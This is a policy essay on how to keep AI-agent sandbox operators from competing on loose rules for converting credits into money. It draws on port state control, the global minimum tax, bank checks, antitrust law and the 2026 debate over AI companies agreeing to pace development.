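Most of these schemes are too new to have produced evidence for or against the warning. The authorities could test it by recording how many applicants come from abroad, how long each scheme takes to admit them and how often it ends tests early. If foreign developers gathered in schemes that almost never ended tests early, leniency would be a more likely explanation than expertise. Expertise would be more likely if those schemes specialised in the developers' kind of system and ended tests early about as often as the others.

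## Port inspections of ships and the global minimum tax

The EU could give crypto firms one rulebook because all 27 member states had already accepted EU law. Sandbox operators have no common authority, and the operator with the loosest rules has the least reason to want one. Countries faced a similar problem in regulating ships and taxing the profits of large companies. They responded with receiving-side control, in which the countries that a ship visits, or where a company does business, apply their own checks regardless of the rules elsewhere.

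### Why shipowners choose a foreign flag

Every merchant ship needs a nationality, and the country whose flag it flies is mainly responsible for enforcing rules on its safety, pollution and crew. An open registry accepts ships whose owners have no other connection with the country. During Prohibition, American operators moved ships to Panama's registry so they could serve alcohol on board, according to Dialogue Earth. Today, owners are more likely to want low taxes, cheap crews or a registry that makes few checks. Lloyd's List's *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states* reports that about three-quarters of the world fleet uses open registries, although the main international transport union has campaigned against them since 1948.

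A registry earns fees from each ship, while an oil spill or collision usually harms some other country. An owner can also change a ship's flag and keep its routes and customers, much as a company can move its charter out of Delaware. Both conditions encourage registries to compete by lowering their standards.

### How port inspections work

Fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU, in January 1982. It now has 27 active members, covering Canada and most of coastal Europe, according to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. Russia's membership has been suspended since 2022. Each member inspects foreign ships in its ports against international conventions, and can detain a ship with serious faults until the owner repairs them.

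The Paris MoU, published in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1996), requires members to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from countries that have not joined a convention. A country therefore can't help its shipowners in members' ports by staying out of a treaty. The MoU also mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. Without a common commitment, Rotterdam could try to win ships from Antwerp by inspecting them less, and the competition for ships would move from registries to ports.

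Members concentrate on the ships most likely to be dangerous. Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* sets intervals of five to six months between periodic inspections for high-risk ships, 10 to 12 months for standard ones and 24 to 36 months for low-risk ones. A low-risk ship must have a good record, a well-performing owner and a flag on the white list, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*. A sound ship can therefore face more frequent inspections because its owner chose a flag that is not on the list.

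The white, grey and black lists compare each flag's detentions over three years with a yardstick of 7% of inspections. For a flag with *N* inspections and *p* = 0.07, the limits are

*Np* ± (0.5 + 1.645 √(*Np*(1 − *p*))).

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. The rest go on the grey list. The gap between the limits allows for chance, because a flag with few inspections could easily have an unusually high or low detention rate.

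In 2023–2025 Panama had 5,731 inspections, which gave limits of 433 and 369 detentions. Its 338 detentions were below both limits and put it on the white list. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, about three times its upper limit of 15. Tunisia had five detentions in 31 inspections, a rate of 16%, but stayed on the grey list because the sample was so small. These figures come from Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Because the standard is fixed, a flag with a worse record than average can be on the white list. Panama's detention rate over those three years was 5.9%, while the yearly average for all flags was around 4%.

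### Whether ships and flags improved

Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2001* criticized some flag states for apparently caring more about revenue than safety. It named São Tomé and Príncipe, Cambodia and Tonga as new registries that had reached the top of the black list in a single year. Malta, Panama, Cyprus and Turkey were also on the list, according to FreightWaves' *Inter-Government Group Unveils “Black List” of Substandard Flags*. All four are now on the white list.

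| | 2001 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 18,681 | 16,474 |
| Detentions | 1,699 | 688 |
| Detentions as a share of inspections | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| Flags on the black list | 25 | 10 |
| Flags on the grey list | 27 | 19 |
| Flags on the white list | 25 | 40 |

Panama moved from the black list to the grey list in the Paris MoU report for 2009 and was on the white list a year later. It had a strong reason to improve, since an amendment that took effect in July 2003 let members ban ships with black-listed flags after repeated detentions. A ban from every port in the region would cost a shipowner far more than a registry's low fees could save.

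There are other possible explanations besides inspections. Malta and Cyprus joined the EU in 2004, which brought other obligations, and both now belong to the Paris MoU. Ships in poor condition may also have changed flags. *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) used six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships and found that those in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag. If Panama's worst ships left for the Comoros, Panama's record would improve without any ship becoming safer.

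But changes of flag within the region can't explain why the overall detention rate fell by more than half. The fall may even understate the improvement, because since 2011 members have focused their inspections more on risky ships, which should raise the rate. Some of the worst ships may instead have moved to parts of the world with weaker inspections, which would have made European waters safer and other waters more dangerous.

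The improvement has also partly reversed. The detention rate was about 3% just before the pandemic and has been near or above 4% since 2022, and the Paris MoU could not trace the increase to any one kind of fault. Vanuatu reached the white list in 2011 and is now on the black list.

Large open registries have kept their business. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest each had at most one negative mark out of 19 in a January 2026 assessment by the International Chamber of Shipping, an industry body. They still compete on taxes, fees and service, but a registry that offers to overlook unsafe ships is less attractive to an owner who needs European ports.

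### Ships that avoid the ports

Inspectors can't board a ship that never calls at their ports. A tanker can load oil in a Russian port on the Baltic, pass Denmark, France and Spain, and unload in India without entering any port in the Paris MoU's region. Many such ships belong to the shadow fleet, tankers that carry oil in breach of Western sanctions and often lack proper insurance. One broker estimated that the fleet had 1,140 oil tankers in August 2025, more than 18% of the world's total, according to the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026).

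Western governments pressed open registries to expel these ships, and many of the ships then took false flags, claiming registrations that the countries never granted, sometimes with papers from a fake registry's website. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, reports that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, listed 587 such ships in November 2026, not all of them tankers, up from 529 in April. The data firm Windward tracked 275 tankers using fraudulent registries in the second quarter of 2026, and about 90% of tankers using such registries were under Western sanctions, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026).

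A ship flying a false flag has no nationality, and the law of the sea allows a warship to board a vessel it reasonably suspects of being stateless. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless. Detentions had already reduced the use of false flags, according to *Russian flag refuge* (2026) by CREA, a research group that favours stricter enforcement. The number of falsely flagged ships in Russia's shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026.

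Many of those ships did not return to stricter registries. Russia's own registry grew from 280 ships to 382 between January 2025 and June 2026, and more than half of the newcomers had flown a false flag after coming under sanctions. A ship that Russia has actually registered can't be boarded as stateless, and The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) adds that Russia provides naval escorts. When the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in March 2026 and drifted in the Mediterranean for more than a month, Russia did not launch a salvage operation, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the ship.

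Port inspections work best on owners who need the ports. Sanctions had cut many of these tankers off from legitimate business in Europe, so a ban from European ports was little threat to them.

### A minimum tax that other countries can collect

Countries also compete for company profits, which can be easier to move than ships. For example, a group can place its patents in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them. The global minimum tax, also known as Pillar Two, is meant to reduce the benefit of doing this. It aims to make groups with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros pay an effective rate of at least 15% in every country where they earn profits.

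Suppose a group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%. The country collects 5, and the group owes a top-up tax of 10. Three rules determine who collects it:

- The low-tax country can collect the 10 itself through a domestic top-up tax.
- If it doesn't, the income inclusion rule lets the parent company's country collect it.
- If the parent's country has not adopted that rule, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates collect it between them.

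| | 15% local tax | 5% local tax, no minimum tax | 5% local tax, top-up collected abroad | 5% local tax plus domestic top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group pays | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Low-tax country collects | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Other countries collect | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Without the minimum tax, a country that cut its rate from 15% to 5% saved the group 10 on every 100 of profit declared there, and the country collected more tax if the cut more than tripled those profits. With the minimum tax, the group saves nothing and has no tax reason to move its profits. Another country collects the 10 instead, so the first country does better to collect the full 15 itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for these large groups from 2025.

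The global minimum tax does not need the low-tax country's agreement, because other countries tax the companies within their own reach. Enforcing it brings in revenue, whereas port inspections cost money, so countries should be less tempted to leave enforcement to others.

The tax still leaves room for competition. A group can exclude from the top-up an amount of profit based on its local payroll and buildings or equipment. If that amount is 40 in the example, the top-up falls to 10% of 60, or 6, and the group saves 4 by operating in the low-tax country. This may be reasonable, since it rewards factories and jobs more than patents held on paper. Governments can also return some of the tax through subsidies. Changes in January 2026 added a safe harbour, an exemption for groups that meet set conditions, for some tax incentives tied to real activity, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *The New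 Pillar Two Framework* (2026). The more generous these incentives become, the more countries can compete through them instead of tax rates.

### The exemption for American groups

The United States never adopted the rules in their standard form. In 2025 Congress considered a "revenge tax" aimed at countries whose taxes it thought unfair to American companies. Congress dropped it, and the G7 announced in June that American groups would get separate treatment. Some EU members were still objecting in December, according to A&O Shearman's *The Side-by-Side Package and the Global Minimum Tax*, but countries reached a deal on 5 January 2026. Danes (2026), in *Pillar Two*, counts 147 jurisdictions in the group that agreed to it, though each must still put the changes into its own law.

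Groups with an American parent can now choose to be exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) gives the stated reason, which is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The exemption applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, and only the United States qualified when the deal was announced, according to RSM (2026). Other countries may apply to qualify. Domestic top-up taxes still cover American groups, and the countries involved will review the arrangement by 2029, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026).

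If the group in the example is American and the low-tax country has no domestic top-up, other countries can therefore no longer use the two cross-border rules to collect the 10. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it largely averages profits and the taxes paid on them across countries. A group that earns 100 where the rate is 5% and 100 where it is 25% pays 15% on average, and probably owes little or nothing more. Countries can therefore attract American profits again by cutting their tax rates.

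Whether a low-tax country benefits from keeping its domestic top-up tax now depends on whose profits it hosts. If they belong mostly to European groups, dropping the tax would hand the revenue to European treasuries. If they belong mostly to American groups, the country could gain by dropping the tax, because the saving might attract more American groups. So far the deal relies on domestic top-up taxes to prevent this kind of competition, but low-tax countries decide whether to keep them.

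### Checks where credits become money

Deployers who want ordinary money have to go through a bank, a card network, a stablecoin issuer or a licensed exchange. These firms could refuse or charge for conversions from sandboxes below a certain standard without the operator's consent. They could often start with the operator, which needs a bank account or a supply of stablecoins to pay its deployers, because checking one operator's payouts is easier than finding thousands of deployers.

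The invoice-checking agent's deployer gained 1,600 dollars a month by moving to an uncapped sandbox, where it could convert 8,000 more credits. If banks charged 10% on conversions above the first 2,000 dollars from any sandbox without a cap, the gain would fall to 800 dollars a month, and the deployer would take 15 months to recover its switching cost, twice as long as before. A 20% charge would eliminate the gain.

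As under the tax rules, banks could waive the charge for an operator that already levied it. The open operator, rather than the banks, could then collect 800 dollars a month from this deployer, and it would have its own reason to discourage large conversions. It would be better to put any money the banks collect into a fund for victims of fraud, because banks that kept it would profit from loosely run sandboxes and might not want them to improve.

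Banks compete, as ports do, and a bank that waived the charge would attract deployers. The checks would therefore probably need the backing of financial regulators or of card networks, whose rules bind all the banks that use them. Regulators already require banks and licensed exchanges to check for money laundering, and a sandbox standard could extend those duties. This would still require coordination, but the institutions involved already answer to public authorities in the countries where deployers want to spend their money.

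A powerful government could weaken the system too. If most large sandboxes were in one country, that country might threaten retaliation until others accepted its rules as equivalent, as the United States did over the minimum tax. The exemption might be justified if those rules were as strict. But it would give operators elsewhere a reason to relocate there, and other governments a reason to ask for the same treatment.

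### Wallets and barter

The owner of a self-hosted wallet controls it directly, with no bank or exchange holding the money. A seller paid through x402 already receives stablecoins this way. The stablecoin issuer can still freeze coins at a particular address, which gives it some control if the sandbox operator pays from a known wallet. But a deployer can quickly exchange the stablecoins for Bitcoin, which has no issuer, and sell the Bitcoin privately or on an unlicensed exchange.

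Deployers' ability to avoid banks limits how much banks can charge. If a deployer could avoid them at a cost of 5% of its money, few deployers would pay a 10% charge. At 5%, the deployer would still gain 1,200 dollars a month by moving to the open sandbox, and it would recover its switching cost in ten months. Action against unlicensed exchanges could make avoidance more expensive, as naval boarding did for false flags, and banks could then charge more.

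Some deployers might do without banks, like tankers that never call at European ports. A bank's refusal would have little effect on a person who spends stablecoins directly. Established firms usually need ordinary money for wages, rent and taxes, so the checks should affect them more. Binance likewise gave in to American regulators when it stood to lose its American business.

Deployers can also take value out of a sandbox without converting credits into money. If the invoice-checking agent's deployer needed 3,000 dollars' worth of computing each month for another business, it could buy that inside the sandbox with credits. This would weaken the cap, but it would leave only 5,000 credits stuck each month, so the gain from moving to an open sandbox would fall from 1,600 to 1,000 dollars. An operator might therefore allow some barter in order to keep a cap on cash. A thief would find computing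 harder to pass on than dollars. The cloud company that supplied the computing would probably want someone to pay it in dollars, and that payment could also be checked.

Data is harder to control. An agent can buy a customer list with credits and send its deployer a copy without involving a bank or cloud company. Two deployers could also agree privately that the first's agent will work for the second's for free inside the sandbox, and that the second deployer will pay the first by bank transfer for "consulting". The bank would see a normal invoice between two firms. Neither deployer could easily complain to the operator if the other cheated, so such deals are more likely between regular partners than between strangers.

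### Legitimate deployers caught by the checks

Suppose a sandbox below the standard has 1,000 deployers and 20 are dishonest. If banks refused all conversions from it, they would block 49 honest deployers for each dishonest one. Banks have little reason to avoid this, since fraud can bring losses and fines, while losing a small customer costs them very little.

Port inspectors are more selective. Even among ships flying Cameroon's flag, about two-thirds of inspections in 2023–2025 ended without a detention. The Paris MoU responds to a flag with a poor record mainly by inspecting its ships more often, and refuses entry only in extreme cases. It issued 19 bans in 2025. A first ban lasts at least three months, a second 12 months, a third 24 months, and a fourth is permanent, according to Baird Maritime's *New port inspection regime for 2011*.

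Banks could similarly hold large conversions from a poorly rated sandbox for a month while they checked them. A month's delay on 8,000 dollars would cost the invoice-checking deployer about 67 dollars each month if money is worth 10% a year to it. The same delay could stop a thief, because victims would have time to complain. The honest deployer would still gain by moving to the open sandbox, so a delay would do little to stop venue shopping. But it would reduce the harm from venue shopping, much as port inspections made ships safer even though owners kept registering them in Panama.

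Rating sandboxes fairly would be difficult, especially new ones. Fraud is probably much rarer among payments than serious faults are among ships, so a yardstick of 1% might suit sandboxes better than the 7% used for ships. Under the Paris MoU's formula, a sandbox would then need about 360 sampled conversions with no faults to reach the white list. A large operator could supply that many in a day, but a new one might take months, and until then its deployers would face delays that deployers using established sandboxes avoided. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections have the same difficulty, since the Paris MoU leaves them off its lists and their ships can't qualify as low risk.

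Wrongly blocked deployers would also need someone other than their bank to appeal to. In 2001 the Paris MoU was testing a review panel for disputed detentions, made up of representatives from three member authorities and the secretariat. Flag states and the firms that certify ships could bring cases to it. A panel for conversions would have to accept complaints directly from deployers, because an operator might not bother to defend a small deployer.

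## What sandbox operators could agree among themselves

Banks can check money as it leaves a sandbox, but operators see much more of what happened to it inside. Operators could also agree to limit conversion. Their options range from publishing figures to letting an outside auditor expel members. The agreements that would do most to prevent a race towards open rules are also the most likely to look like a cartel.

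### Published conversion data

Under the weakest agreement, each operator would publish its conversion rules and monthly totals for active deployers, earnings, conversions and fraud complaints. No operator would have to change its rules. The figures would make it harder to exempt large deployers privately or to stop screening withdrawals. That might be enough for two operators who would each keep their rules strict if they trusted the other to do the same, as in the game at *k* = 0.4.

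A member could cheat by paying some deployers through an affiliated company or by recording conversions as refunds. Arithmetic would expose careless cheating. If a sandbox has 1,000 deployers and caps each at 2,000 dollars a month, no more than 2 million dollars should leave it in a month. Anyone can add up stablecoin payments from an operator's known wallets, but an accountant would have to compare bank transfers with the published total.

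The figures would also tell deployers which sandbox is loosest, so publication alone could speed up a race.

### Shared identity checks

An operator that expels a deployer for fraud protects only its own sandbox, because the deployer can open an account at another. Operators could prevent this by verifying who is behind each account and keeping a common list of the people and firms they have expelled. They could compare codes derived from identity documents instead of exchanging names. For services that people can use anonymously, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests that an agent could prove someone had authorised it without revealing who. A sandbox that pays out money would need more, since somebody must have checked the identity behind the code.

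An operator that joins a shared list of expelled deployers might still admit one who brings in large fees. It might also keep quiet about its own expulsions, leaving rivals exposed to the same thieves, or list an honest deployer who was about to move to a competitor. Testers who applied under listed identities could find out whether members use the list. Unreported expulsions are harder to detect, though a run of fraud complaints that never led to a listing would be a clue. A wrongly listed deployer would have good reason to appeal, so a panel that demanded the evidence behind each listing would uncover this abuse. No version of the list would stop a thief who pays someone with a clean record to open the account.

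### A common waiting period

Members could agree to hold every conversion for at least 14 days, which would give cheated buyers time to complain, much as a hold by banks would. At the same 10% a year, the delay would cost the invoice-checking agent's deployer about 38 dollars a month on 10,000 dollars of earnings, which is too little to justify moving to another sandbox.

A member could keep to the waiting period but lend the deployer the money on the first day. Test withdrawals might miss this, because the member could reserve such loans for its best customers. An auditor could look for loans repaid from the deployer's next conversion. Loans from an independent lender would matter less, because the lender would lose its money if the operator cancelled the conversion and so would have a reason to check the deployer.

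A waiting period could lead operators to loosen their caps. Two operators that would lose 40% of their revenue to fraud under open rules can both stay tight. If the waiting period halved that loss, the first to open would keep 64 instead of the 50 it gets when both are tight. The other would then open too, leaving each with 40. Outsiders might still be better off if fraud is the main danger, because fewer thefts would succeed. They could be worse off if the main danger is a crash spreading to ordinary firms, since much more money could leave after the two weeks.

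### A common conversion cap

Only an agreement on the cap itself would stop operators from competing over how much deployers can convert. The agreement could set a minimum standard and let each member be stricter, as the exchanges' 1994 policy did.

The cap on converting credits should be set in dollars, because under a cap of 2,000 credits an operator could pay out 3,000 dollars by valuing each credit at 1.50 dollars. It should apply to each verified person or firm across all members' sandboxes, or a deployer could convert 2,000 dollars in each of five sandboxes. It should also count loans and cash bonuses. Even then, a member could sell favoured deployers cheap computing for credits, and they could use that computing in another business.

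Besides the published totals, members could rely on one another's complaints, since an operator that lost several large deployers would want to know what its rival had offered them. Members could also each pay a deposit, which they would lose if they broke the agreement. In the game, with open rules costing 25% of revenue, the only open operator among ten keeps 48 a month instead of 10. It would gain 114 if the others took three months to discover the breach, so the deposit would have to exceed 11 months of an honest member's revenue, which young firms might not be able to afford. With only two operators, three months of cheating would gain 30, less than one month's revenue.

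### An outside auditor with power to exclude

Operators that police their rivals may overlook breaches or invent them. An outside auditor could instead inspect records, interview staff, make test withdrawals and expel members who break the rules. This would be most useful where outsiders can't see whether an operator is complying, such as in how carefully it screens withdrawals.

But expulsion also frees an operator from the agreement. In the ten-operator game, an expelled member could open its rules and keep 48 a month while the others kept 4. Expulsion would deter this only if it cost the operator about four-fifths of that 48. Members might manage this if buyers or banks dealt only with sandboxes the auditor had approved, which would be a private version of receiving-side control. Otherwise they would depend on public authorities. Karpf makes a similar point about AI companies in *Okay,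 But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that supervisors inside banks have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

An operator could also try to influence the auditor, most easily if it chose and paid the auditor itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that the AI company Anthropic hired Accenture to evaluate its safety practices for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a contract that large might hesitate to lose the customer, though this doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient. Sandbox operators could pay auditors from a common fund, assign them by lot and have a second auditor recheck some of their work. A large member could still threaten to leave if the auditor was strict, and the remaining members would have to be willing to let it go.

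### Why competition law stands in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm. A few kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts don't consider any justification for them.

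A common cap could be one of these. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers agreed to stop giving retailers short-term credit, and the Supreme Court treated this as price fixing because credit terms are part of the price. An agreement on when and how much deployers can withdraw looks similar. The cap costs the invoice-checking agent's deployer 1,600 dollars a month, the same as a fee of 16% of its earnings.

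In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, such as those that fix trading conditions or limit technical development. An agreement can still be lawful if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A conversion cap may have difficulty meeting the consumer-benefit condition, since many of the people it protects never use a sandbox. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, benefits to society count only if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers in the market.

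The European carmakers in the Commission's case worked together lawfully on technology to reduce emissions, then formed a cartel by agreeing not to do better than the law required. They were fined about a billion dollars, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Sandbox operators could probably develop fraud checks together, but they would take a much larger risk by agreeing not to use better checks to offer faster conversion.

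### The rule of reason and college sport

Operators could avoid per se condemnation by relying on the reasoning in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport, had limited how many football games its member colleges could show on television. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because colleges cannot produce competitive sport without agreeing on some rules, such as who may play. The Court still struck down the plan, because it raised prices and reduced the number of televised games without making the sport more competitive.

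*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) is closer to a conversion cap because it concerned limits on what colleges could give their athletes. A challenger must first show that a rule substantially harms competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit to competition, but they lose if the challenger shows that a much less restrictive rule would achieve it. The Court unanimously upheld an order blocking limits on education-related benefits, such as postgraduate scholarships, and held that the NCAA's social aims did not exempt it from antitrust law. It also warned judges not to demand the least restrictive rule possible.

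Sandbox operators would find it harder than colleges to claim that they need a common rule, because each can run a capped sandbox alone. They could argue that a shared fraud system makes buyers more willing to trade. Deployers might accept that but answer that the 14-day waiting period stops most of the fraud and costs 38 dollars a month instead of 1,600. The cap would then be hard to defend unless operators had evidence of a danger that delay doesn't reduce, such as a crash.

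Sandbox operators could not safely argue that competition over conversion is itself too dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected such an argument from engineers, who had banned competitive bidding because, they said, low prices would endanger public safety (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where a risk is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside the transaction. A crash that reached ordinary firms might qualify, but a rise in fraud probably would not.

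### Standards and supervised self-regulation

Operators could write a voluntary standard for safe conversion. Under the 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no problem under Article 101 if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use it on fair terms. A voluntary standard is easier to defend, but it can't stop an operator from leaving. Its effect would depend on buyers and banks preferring operators who meet it.

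Competitors can also manipulate standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that makers of steel electrical conduit could face antitrust liability for recruiting 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. Deployers, buyers and new operators would therefore need real votes on a conversion standard, and large operators should not be able to fill the meeting with their own recruits.

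A self-regulatory body under a public supervisor can impose binding rules, as American stock exchanges do under the SEC. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to review them and was using it. But the exchange lost *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), despite SEC supervision, after it made its members cut their private wires to a Dallas dealer without giving him reasons or a hearing. An operators' association that expelled members or listed deployers would probably have to give them reasons and a hearing.

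No authority supervises sandbox operators the way the SEC supervises exchanges, so a legislature would first have to create or designate one. The legislature could instead impose the cap directly, and the operators would then need no agreement. Felstead points out that companies obeying a binding legal duty are not conspiring. Either way, the rules would apply only to operators within the country's jurisdiction.

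### The 2026 debate about slowing AI development

The companies that build the most capable AI models proposed a comparable agreement in 2026, but about the speed of development. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing development. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

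In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi emphasises that they wanted to prepare for later coordination and did not call for an immediate slowdown. In September, a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) went further and called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent verification.

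Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps that month. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step would need government support and mentioned mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

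The law firm distinguishes an agreement to slow development from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would look much more favourably on the second kind. Felstead finds a similar pattern in proposals for pausing development when a model fails a safety test:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but also little assurance that rivals will do the same.
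- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement. One company's failed test can still restrict another company's products, though.
- If the companies formally promise one another to pause, they risk per se condemnation.

Felstead adds that the features that make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for breaking it, also help to prove an illegal agreement. The same applies to conversion, where published totals, deposits and the auditor's reports would be useful evidence for anyone suing the operators.

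Officials mostly rejected an antitrust exemption but left room for cooperation. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are seeking "barriers to entry". It also says that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the acting head of antitrust at the Department of Justice, offered to meet any company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division earlier, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

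Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. A list of expelled deployers resembles that kind of sharing more than a cap does, particularly if the list contains no prices or business plans. Operators could describe the list to the Department of Justice and ask for a business-review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

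Lawyers disagreed about the AI companies' chances. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, who argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. He thought the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which protects limits that a wider lawful collaboration needs, would cover them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had trapped themselves by calling for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that would slow releases as a consequence. The sandbox operators' wording would matter too, but they would also need a real joint project.

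By the end of November, Amodei (2026) had turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the legislation included "speed limits" on AI systems that build their successors, possibly a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks, which it could do alone and therefore without antitrust risk. Some lawmakers thought these measures were too weak and wanted to ban systems too powerful for people to control.

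Sandbox operators would find it easier to verify an agreement than AI companies do. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance, and that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Conversions, by contrast, usually leave a record at a bank or on a blockchain. Barter and private deals between deployers don't, so a cap on cash would be much easier to enforce than a limit on everything of value that leaves a sandbox.

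### Whether a cap would protect large operators

A new sandbox has few buyers and no record of treating deployers fairly, so faster conversion may be the best thing it can offer. A common cap would prevent it from offering that, while established operators would keep their existing advantages. If those operators held a dollar for every credit, they would also earn interest on the credits that the cap kept deployers from converting. The invoice-checking agent's deployer has 96,000 credits stuck after a year, which at 4% interest would earn the operator 3,840 dollars a year.

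Critics accused the AI companies of something similar. The Indian Express reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing rules under an antitrust waiver. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science advisory council, claimed that Anthropic was lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ training computations. That is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, so the law would also cover many small firms. Amodei had said in August that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the leading companies (Fortune, 2026). The threshold is a better test of such claims than anyone's stated motives, because it determines which companies must pay to comply.

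Sandbox operators could exempt newcomers, but basing the exemption on market share would be risky. If every operator with less than 5% of the trade were exempt, ten of them could together host almost half the market under open rules, and a large operator might split itself into small ones to qualify. A limit on the total dollars leaving each month would address the risk more directly. A newcomer with 50 deployers could let them convert everything until the total reached, say, 1 million dollars a month. Sandboxes under common ownership would share one limit.

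The interest on stuck credits should go to the deployers or to fraud victims, so that operators don't profit from a low cap. Deployers could also have the right to close their accounts and receive the whole balance over 12 months. The invoice-checking agent's deployer would then get its 96,000 dollars at 8,000 a month, instead of waiting four years under the ordinary cap. This would make it easier to switch to an open sandbox, but without it, operators would be enforcing the cap by withholding deployers' savings. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* warns against platforms using fraud prevention as a pretext for protecting their competitive position.

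An expiry date would help separate the two reasons. If the cap lapsed after two years unless an outside body renewed it, operators would have to show what it had prevented. They might struggle to show that it had prevented a crash, and the body would have to decide based on simulations and near misses. Evidence on fraud would be easier to collect. Members could raise the cap for a random half of deployers for three months, keep the waiting period for everyone, and compare the two groups' fraud losses.
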